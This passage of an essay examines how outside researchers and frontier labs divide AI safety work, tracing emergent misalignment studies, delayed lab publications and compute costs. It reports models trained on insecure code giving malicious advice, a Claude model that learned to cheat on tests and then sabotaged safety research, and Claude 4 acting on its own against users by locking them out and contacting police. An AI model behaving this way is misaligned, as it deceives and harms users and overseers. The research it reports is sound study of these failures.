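Outside researchers developed one of those versions, the R-lens, which led to an improvement in Anthropic's own tool. The R-lens changes how the Jacobians are calculated so that the lens is more faithful in a model's early layers. It uses layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its causes, which Transluce's method for selecting neurons also draws on. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens, another Fellows project, in *Circuits Updates*. The J++ lens includes the R-lens's improvement. It also sorts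 a layer's activity into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor readings. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey named the R-lens, linked to it and released their own code, so the outsiders got proper credit in print. They may not keep that credit. Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where a contribution becomes so much a part of later work that people stop citing its source. Anyone can now use the J++ lens in place of the J-lens without learning that part of it came from outside Anthropic.

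## Emergent misalignment: an outside finding that the labs took up

The R-lens improved a tool that Anthropic had already built. Outsiders have also led the labs to start new lines of research, and the clearest case began in February 2025 with the paper "Emergent Misalignment". Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and their coauthors trained a well-behaved model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The senior author, Owain Evans, runs Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Within about nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published studies of the effect, and Anthropic was using a remedy for it when training Claude.

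### The insecure-code experiment

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user, apparently a beginner, asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the fine-tuned model neutral questions. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the model sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills when a user said they were bored. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis and at other times Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

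The team also trained comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered.

| Extra training | Malicious answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|
| None | Essentially 0% |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on a wider set |
| Secure code, in reply to nearly the same requests | About 1 or 2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user wanted for a computer security class | Far fewer |
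| Compliance with harmful requests | Very few |

The 6 percent is the fairer figure because the team chose the wider set in advance, while the eight questions tended to bring out bad answers. The security-class model was trained on insecure code too, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. It also seems to matter that the assistant is deceiving someone.

The last comparison rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had jailbroken the model, so that it helped with requests it would normally refuse. Researchers already knew fine-tuning could do this. But the jailbroken model rarely volunteered anything malicious, and the insecure-code model was much less willing than the jailbroken one to explain how to build a bomb.

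Evans's tentative explanation is that a helpful assistant would be very unlikely to write flawed code, and one way training can make such code likely is by making the assistant more malicious in general. Once the assistant nearly always writes flawed code, further training changes it little, which might be why it still gives normal answers most of the time.

### An accident that cost little

The team discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. The insecure-code model rated itself surprisingly low on alignment, so Betley asked it some open-ended questions to see whether the rating was accurate. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model. Before releasing the results, the team described the experiment to AI researchers, who failed to predict the outcome when asked.

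The experiment's materials came largely from the labs. The researchers adapted the coding tasks from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper, and Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude had written the insecure solutions. The model was OpenAI's GPT‑4o. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), any paying developer could fine-tune it from August 2024, at $25 per million tokens of training text. Evans dates the discovery to November 2024.

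If the examples averaged 500 tokens, a single pass through all 6,000 would have cost $75. The whole study cost far more because it needed many such runs and a good deal of staff time, but it didn't need a data center or special permission. The consultancy AE Studio later got similar behavior from GPT-4o for about $10, according to Al-Sibai's *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*.

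Access to GPT-4o probably still mattered. The team also found the effect in open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that weaker models showed much less of it with this data. Someone with only those models might have seen a few strange answers and blamed sloppy training. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users in May 2026, so a newcomer can no longer repeat the main experiment.

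OpenAI could have made the discovery much earlier. Evans thought the effect might well exist in the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had before it released ChatGPT, and said, "I don't think this was that hard to discover". Several well-equipped companies had had the means to find it for about two years, but the finding came from a team that happened to ask a coding model about dinner parties. Someone else may well have reached it eventually, as Merton would expect.

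### Two explanations in the same month

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported OpenAI's attempt to explain the effect. They reproduced it and produced more of it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test questions and increased each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehavior. They also reduced each one in the fine-tuned models to see whether those models recovered. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from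 morally dubious characters. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they had tested.

This was three months after DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Wang and colleagues wrote that autoencoders had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, but acknowledged that the case was easy because they already knew what misbehavior to look for.

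Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others studied the same problem in small open-weight models and published two papers that month. Wang and colleagues cite both papers as concurrent work and describe their results. The first paper reports the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and stayed coherent 99 percent of the time, which made it better for studying the effect than the original GPT-4o.

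For the second paper, Soligo and others looked for the cause without an autoencoder. They took the average internal activity during misaligned answers and subtracted the average during aligned ones, which gives a direction d. If u is d scaled to length one, and h is the model's activity at some point, then

h′ = h − (h · u)u

removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. If h were (3, 4) and u were (1, 0), for example, h′ would be (0, 4). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one such direction throughout a model cut its misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. It also points out that all the models in that comparison came from one released model, so the result showed agreement across training sets but not across different base models.

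OpenAI and the Turner and Soligo group each found a direction that turned the misbehavior up or down, using different methods and different models. In one respect this is a better example of multiple discovery than the sparse autoencoder papers, because neither team needed the other's result. But both started from Betley's paper, and the Turner and Soligo group had some connection to a lab. Its follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), had two other coauthors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, both of DeepMind.

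### What the labs could add

OpenAI could run experiments that needed its own unreleased models. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer and the model gets no examples to copy. Rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment. This suggests the model already contained something like a malicious character, since a single score carries too little information to teach one. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to a "bad boy persona."

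They also tested "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer every request and keeps for internal use. Fine-tuning on bad advice corrupted these as well. Even before the experiment, one of them sometimes recommended suicide in response to ordinary personal questions. Evans described a similar discovery at Anthropic in 2026, where helpful-only models used in development had some unintended malicious tendencies. Outsiders could not have found either problem unless the labs gave them access to the models.

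Anthropic made the experiment more realistic. In the study Evans described to 80,000 Hours, the company trained a Claude model much as it trains its commercial models, on coding tasks, some of which could be passed by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then became deceptive in other ways. When the researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. OpenAI had tried something similar with o3-mini and GPT-4o and found more deception, but no misaligned answers on its main test.

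The finding also changed how Anthropic trains its models. The security-class comparison had suggested that training on bad behavior does less harm if the user has asked for that behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) turned this idea into a training method. If some training examples cheat on software tests, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. The model is then less likely to learn to cheat in general. The team included Anthropic Fellows and staff from Anthropic and Redwood Research. They credited Tan, a co-first author on "Emergent Misalignment", and others with studying the method at the same time and proposing its name.

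In Anthropic's cheating experiment, prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the other misbehavior. The Decoder reported that the company already used the technique when training Claude, as a backstop against cheating it had missed. An outside team could invent such a method and test it on a small model, but only Anthropic could use it to train Claude. In 2026, OpenAI began asking whether training a model in a few good traits would make it behave better in general.

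### What outsiders did with open models

Much of the later work on what causes emergent misalignment came from people using open-weight models. Soligo and colleagues asked why a model becomes malicious in general when it could learn to give bad advice on only one subject. They showed that it can learn the narrow habit if training also penalizes it for drifting from the original model's behavior. But the general habit fits the training data better and survives small changes to the model more easily, so training without that penalty tends to produce it.

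In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn extended OpenAI's persona analysis to four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made a normal model misbehave up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI had also looked at what text activated its features, but other researchers can download the models and documents the Bonn team used and check the result.

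Outsiders also tested the proposed fixes. Wang and colleagues had reported that just over a hundred examples of secure code could realign a misaligned GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an equally quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They did not rerun OpenAI's experiment, but their result is a reason to rerun it.

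More worryingly, Evans's group found that a model can look almost fully aligned on ordinary questions and still give malicious answers when a question resembles the bad examples it was trained on. This happened with each of the three remedies they tried: mixing in good data, retraining on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In one experiment, the team mixed poisonous seafood recipes into a larger set of normal ones. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money in the maritime industry. Anthropic therefore can't rely on ordinary test questions to rule out such a hidden weakness in Claude, though the result doesn't show that Claude has one.

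Some of the outside criticism applies to the original finding. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reports on models trained to express odd but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of coherent replies were misaligned, and after training on scatological ones, 4.5 percent were. An earlier study had found 4 percent after training on malicious code. Evans has suggested that models may also associate bad taste with a bad character. Even so, a rate of about 5 percent in an open model can't by itself show that malicious training was responsible, though this objection is weaker against the 20 and 40 percent results.

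### Who kept the credit

OpenAI's researchers were careful to credit the discovery in their paper. The second sentence of their abstract says that Betley and his coauthors discovered the effect, and Wang and colleagues kept that wording when the paper appeared at ICLR 2026. They also thanked Evans for feedback. The company's public announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), was less careful. It opens by attributing the finding to "existing research", without naming anyone.

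Some of the credit went to OpenAI. *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that OpenAI researchers discovered the phenomenon. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) lists what is plainly the same paper twice in its references, once under Betley's name and once under OpenAI's. These are examples of the Matthew effect, but they may be rare.

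Specialists mostly credit the discovery to Betley and his coauthors, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) both do. The original team also published a version in *Nature* in January 2026, which Nature Asia promoted under their names. Citation totals would be a poor way to compare Betley's original paper with OpenAI's, which came out four months later and answered a different question. A researcher who cites only OpenAI for the persona explanation is not denying Betley credit.

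Credit for the explanation also seems to have been shared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) lists the OpenAI and Soligo papers together in its review of the evidence. But when 80,000 Hours asked Evans about reasoning models, he said OpenAI and Anthropic had shown the effect in them. He didn't mention a paper by Chua and others that Wang and colleagues had listed as concurrent work on that question.

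The original team had some advantages that an unknown outsider would lack. Evans was already well known in AI safety, and the finding was startling and easy to explain in a tweet. Evans thought his earlier paper, "Taken out of context", was also good but had been harder to explain. The team had put its data and code online, so anyone who doubted the result could test it. By the time OpenAI published, many specialists already associated the effect with Betley's paper.

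### A crowded topic that no lab started

The same openness made it easy for other researchers to study the topic. By late 2026, researchers had produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, wrong answers to math problems, and innocuous facts that together pointed to Hitler. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) linked it to training a model to forget something. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Meta, presented another study at ICML.

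Many outsiders were therefore working on the same question, as the convergence prediction implies, but an outside team had posed it. OpenAI may have drawn in more researchers by showing that the topic mattered to a lab, and its account gave later researchers something to test. The Bonn group, for example, took both the persona hypothesis and the general method from that account. But the topic was already popular when OpenAI took it up, and a surprising result with free data and cheap experiments would probably have attracted many researchers anyway.

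The many researchers who followed up on the original claim gave it far more outside scrutiny than most alignment papers get, but they did less to settle why the effect happens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that most follow-ups only report another coincidental discovery without testing a general principle. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three competing explanations, which attribute the effect to a malicious persona, to the intentions implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. Supporters of each explanation had mostly used different models, data and training methods, so the published results couldn't show which one was best.

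## Safety results that labs publish late or not at all

When Betley's team found emergent misalignment, they could not tell whether a frontier lab had already seen the effect and not published it. Nothing suggests that one had, but independent researchers often have to make this kind of guess when choosing a project. If a lab publishes early, they can build on its result or work on something else. If it publishes late, they may already have spent half a year on the same experiment. If it never publishes, they may unknowingly repeat its work. They may also avoid a question because they assume the lab is handling it, and if everyone does that, nobody answers it in public.

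Labs delay or withhold safety results for several reasons. Sometimes nobody writes the work up, and sometimes managers delay a paper to protect the business. Labs withhold some findings because publishing them would help attackers, and they may save others for the documents that accompany a new model.

### Work that nobody writes up

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in the MATS training program, collects what current and former lab employees have said about publishing. In his July 2025 reflections on working at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. He said that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it.

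In *Announcing*, a December 2025 post introducing the OpenAI alignment team's new blog, a team member similarly recalls joining in January and finding more safety research than expected. Much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers don't use LessWrong.

Some unpublished work still reaches people outside the labs. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, so an outsider with friends at the labs can probably guess what the labs know much better than one who lives far away and knows nobody there.

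### Delays at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, they complained that managers held some papers for up to six months and refused to release others, including papers that gave away sensitive details of Gemini or made it look worse than its competitors. They said managers also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems, to avoid seeming hostile.

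DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said it was balancing its commitment to research against strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

None of these accounts names a safety paper that DeepMind delayed for commercial reasons. The six-month embargo reportedly covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, and it is unclear how much safety work that includes. The month before, DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, although those reflected badly on a research method rather than on Gemini.

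In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025), who studies attacks on AI systems, explained why he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He chose not to give details. He expected Anthropic to treat safety work as research and publish it, but admitted that he had received special treatment and that someone else might not get the same assurances.

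One DeepMind researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer". A lab that keeps too much of its work secret may therefore lose researchers, which puts some limit on secrecy. The Next Web pointed out that DeepMind's enormous citation counts had overshadowed other researchers, who might get more attention now that DeepMind is delaying papers. But Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the startup founder it interviewed, thought that losing access to DeepMind's work would hurt them far more than the attention would help.

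### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

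The case for secrecy is strong here because a published method could help attackers until old cryptography is replaced. That takes time, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. They nevertheless defended continuing the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Like Merton, she assumes that someone else would probably make the same discoveries.

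The companies may have found the same weaknesses independently, but they did not say whether they had, and without dates nobody outside can tell who was first. An academic who finds one of these weaknesses next month could be the first to publish it and later learn that a company had known about it for some time. Readers of the announcement also learned that there were weaknesses to find, and could rule out one place to look. This gives both honest researchers and attackers a reason to start searching.

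### Results that arrive with a product

Frontier labs often report safety tests in a system card or model card, a document about how they built and tested a new model. Commenters on the closed-door post discussed a finding that Anthropic first reported in the Claude 4 system card. When researchers told the model to take initiative and gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, it sometimes locked the user out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. An outsider studying the same behavior could have guessed that Anthropic would publish new results with its next Claude model, but she could not have guessed that they would include the result she was working on.

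Labs do not always publish safety documents on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in early April that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that August that Google had published a six-page card three weeks after the model first became available, and that British lawmakers had complained about the delay. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. Until a card is published, outsiders can use the model but don't know which tests the lab has already run.

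### Safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" only when a lab's decision-makers choose not to publish important safety research straight away for reasons of commercial gain, such as publicity, marketing or regulation.

Labs may have commercial reasons to delay or withhold safety results. A company that alone knows how to make a model reliable can sell that reliability to corporate customers, and could comply sooner than its rivals if governments tightened the rules. One that discovers an effective but expensive precaution might keep it quiet to avoid being asked why it isn't using it. Publishing a safety problem without a solution also brings bad publicity, and a former OpenAI policy researcher told the author that papers about such problems had become much harder to publish. One commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for its openness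 about Claude 4.

The author predicts that labs will waste effort duplicating one another's work, as will outsiders who have to guess what the labs are doing. The author also expects outsiders to neglect some obvious questions because they wrongly assume that a lab is working on them. The neglect seems worse than the duplication, because repeating an experiment at least tests the finding again.

But the author concedes that benign reasons, such as lack of time and results too small to be worth a paper, "likely explain the bulk of unpublished safety research today". The clearest evidence of hoarding comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at companies there, who described safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than something to share for the public good. Those companies cannot put a car on the road until they show it is safe, so they have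 more to gain from such knowledge than an AI lab does.

Lab employees disagree about how much pressure there is. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met pushback on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said the company favored publishing safety work, but that teams weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

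Another commenter doubted that customers would pay for a lower risk of human extinction, since everyone bears that risk whichever company they buy from. If so, one would expect labs to hoard mainly the techniques that prevent everyday failures. The author replied that the two kinds of risk overlap, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks would alarm both customers and people worried about catastrophe.

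All of this evidence comes from a handful of recollections, several of them anonymous. The author called for a study of how often labs publish safety work compared with other research. That would help, but it would miss projects that never became papers, and employees who know about those projects may not feel free to discuss them. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were frustrated by legal restrictions on what they could say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it did not hold former employees to its lifetime ban on criticism and had changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers wanted the old contracts changed too. Outside assessors who work inside labs also accept limits on what they publish.

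### What the labs tell one another

The closed-door post recommended supporting the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Forum's agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. One reader replied that some industry groups have real power while others are an easy way to get good publicity, and asked how many people the Forum employed, whom they answered to, and what its workshops had achieved. The author accepted the criticism, noted that the full agreement was not public, and suggested that "engage with" was better advice than "support".

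In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how much difference the exchange has made. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the kinds of information that the members' information-sharing agreement covers. The list does not include methods for making models safer, so a lab could apparently keep a new alignment technique from the other members without breaking the agreement.

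The exchange is also confidential, and the Forum plans to open it first to other frontier AI companies. Sharing results this way may keep the labs from repeating one another's work, but it doesn't help independent researchers decide what to work on and could leave them further behind the labs.

### When a lab may already have the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about a lab can push an outsider away from a useful project. Suppose she would get 100 points of credit for publishing a result first, but only 40 if a lab published it before she finished. Other outsiders have stayed away because they assume the lab has the answer. If she and the lab both say nothing, the public will have to wait another two years. Let q be the chance that the lab publishes before she finishes. Then

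expected credit = 100 − 60q

expected public benefit = 24(1 − q) months

where the benefit is how much sooner the public gets the result because of her.

She could instead study an equally useful question that no lab cares about. That would earn her 85 points, but another outsider would answer it six months later anyway, so the public would get the answer only six months sooner.

If q is 0.4, the first project is worth 76 points to her and 14.4 months to the public. She gains by switching to the second, and the public loses more than half the benefit. Her interests and the public's conflict in this way whenever q is between 0.25 and 0.75.

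Her decision depends heavily on the penalty for coming second. If the penalty is 21 percent, as in the protein races, her expected credit is 100 − 21q and she should switch only if q is above 0.71, so the conflict almost disappears. An outsider who overestimates the penalty, as the surveyed biologists did, may abandon a question that the public badly needs someone to answer openly.

The example also assumes that her work is worthless to the public if the lab publishes first, but *On closed-door AI safety research* gives good reasons in a footnote to doubt this. Repeating a lab's experiment in a different setup can confirm the result or show that it doesn't hold for other models, and an open version is available to every lab.

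An independent researcher who knew that a lab would never publish its result would lose nothing by pursuing the same question. She stays away because she doesn't know whether the lab will publish, so the lab could help her just by announcing which results it does not intend to release.

### Early notes and work in progress

Labs sometimes publish much sooner than they need to. In 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* committed the company to sharing its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". In December 2025, OpenAI opened an alignment blog, meant as a kind of lab notebook. According to its first post, *Hello World*, the blog is for ideas that are too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper, including work that the company would not otherwise have published.

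OpenAI's post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment that mostly failed. The experiment tested whether showing a model documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems partway through training would affect its later behavior. Documents about bad behavior did make the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The researchers said they were sharing these early results hoping to prompt more research. Outsiders planning the same experiment can now skip it or look for conditions in which the method works.

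Anthropic also publishes short reports between launches. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists new ones from May, June and July 2026, including a set of transcripts for testing whether AI monitors miss bad behavior.

Early notes show outsiders what a lab has just tried, but not what it plans to do next. The closed-door post's other proposals include tax breaks for publishing safety research, a legal duty to publish some of it, and confidential audits to check for hoarding, but none would show outsiders what a lab is working on now. A public register could, if labs entered each question when they started on it and gave a date by which they would either publish or say they wouldn't.

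Labs would leave anything commercially sensitive out of such a register, and might list questions they had barely begun in order to keep others away. Structural biologists once had an informal version of the same idea, a custom of not working on a protein that a rival was already studying, but it did not last.

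## Computing power and automated safety research

Even if outside researchers knew what every lab was working on, they would still have to pay for their own experiments. The cost of a safety experiment ranges from a few dollars to more than most universities could raise. Compute is also more useful than it used to be, because AI agents can now do part of a researcher's job.

### How universities fell behind

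In 2012 a neural network running on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games, won the ImageNet image recognition contest, a result few researchers had expected. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used this surprise to study how the rise of deep learning, which needs a great deal of compute, changed who published AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and some not. They used the non-AI conferences, which deep learning had barely affected, to estimate who would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had never taken off.

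By this estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

These numbers show who gained from deep learning, but compute was only one possible reason for the gains. Ahmed and Wahed inferred compute's role partly from the papers' wording, which showed that large firms focused more on deep learning than universities did. Firms also had private data and could pay much higher salaries. Between 2004 and 2018, they hired 180 professors away from North American universities.

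*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and classed as large the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic groups built about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10 percent by the early 2020s. The paper also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Groups with an author from industry used hardware five times as powerful as other groups did.

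Academics' share could shrink even if they did no less, since companies were training many more models. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that academics often choose questions that need little compute. But universities working alone produced only one of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, and more than one university probably wanted to train a model that large.

We have no equivalent figures for 2026. We also don't know how much compute safety nonprofits have, or how much of the capacity in public programs, such as the US National AI Research Resource, goes to safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra.

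### What three projects cost

A rough calculation shows how much the cost of safety research varies. Running a language model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and training a network takes about 6. Suppose that a good GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Then

GPU-hours = operations / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

and multiplying by $3 gives the cost.

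| Project | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.05 | $0.15 |
| Training 420 sparse autoencoders on that model | 1.9 × 10²² | 13,000 | $40,000 |
| Repeating a frontier training run | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $210 million |

The first row is modeled on DeepMind's harmful-intent probe, which used about 7,900 prompts. I assume 500 tokens per prompt. Fitting the probe adds almost no time, so the experiment takes about three minutes.

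The second row is based on training ten autoencoders for each of the model's 42 layers, with different sparsity penalties. Each has 131,072 features and is trained on 8 billion tokens, as many as Anthropic used in 2023. An academic group could pay for this with a decent grant, but it would also need an engineer. Saving the model's activity to disk would take about 2.4 petabytes, and recomputing it for each autoencoder would cost extra.

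The run size in the third row, 10²⁶ operations, is an assumption. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would finish a run of that size in about a month. A lab that owns its chips would pay less than the rental price, but the total leaves out salaries, data and the smaller runs that come first.

Much safety research is relatively cheap. Betley's team could have fine-tuned a model on insecure code for about $75 a run, and Makwana ran the Jacobian lens backward on a laptop. Training somewhat larger models is still affordable. The blogger 152334h quotes a paper on alignment training whose researchers fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on a single GPU and models with 32 billion on four. The blogger complains that the paper includes almost no other details about the training, which would hinder anyone trying to repeat it, even with enough GPUs.

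Testing agents on long tasks costs more, even when someone else trained the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on one reasoning test with the standard setup, in a run that cost $26,000. With a setup that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent and the run cost $19,000. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have badly underestimated the model. Limits on compute can mislead safety testers in a similar way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how capable the agent appears, and even how fast AI seems to be progressing.

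Only questions about large-scale training itself require something like the third row. For example, a researcher might want to know whether removing certain documents from the training data would make a frontier model more honest. She could try this on a small model, but she would have to guess whether the result carries over to a frontier model.

### How the advantage compounds, and where it stops

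Merton described how universities turned recognition into equipment and students, which brought more recognition. Frontier labs have a similar cycle that also includes sales. A lab with more compute can train a better model, and the revenue and investment that model brings in pay for more compute. Researchers also want to work where they can run the most interesting experiments, so good equipment attracts the people who will make the best use of it.

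The lab's researchers can also use its newest models before anyone else. In December 2026, Lifland pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while the best public model scored 179.4. Lifland compared this gap to the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so outsiders were about one release behind.

A lab can't use the same chips for research and for customers at the same time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. This trade-off came up in ten of the interviews. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If that is right, a lab has a strong reason to keep compute for itself, although it still has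 to earn money.

For many safety questions, the labs' lead in computing power doesn't matter to independent researchers. Probing a 9-billion-parameter model costs 15 cents however many GPUs OpenAI has, and the price falls as chips improve. Independent researchers fall behind only on questions about the most capable current models, because the cost of answering those rises as the models grow.

Open-weight models help outsiders by sparing them the cost of training. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3 percent of the conference. The release may also have drawn researchers toward studying the same models. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies can encourage research on topics they care about by choosing what to release. Meta's researchers, for instance,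 hoped that releasing their OPT models would bring outside help with bias and toxic language.

Labs release tools as well as models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) provides code for an agent that finds and fixes safety failures, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with little human help. The models that run such agents are getting cheaper. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Willison. The more capable Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

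### Agents that look for fixes

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that "today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers". They had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. In 800 combined hours, the agents found a method that recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

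Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers already had tests for, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce each failure in an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

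For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. The agent would then share the score with the other four, who could build on the method. The rules forbade training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

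On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

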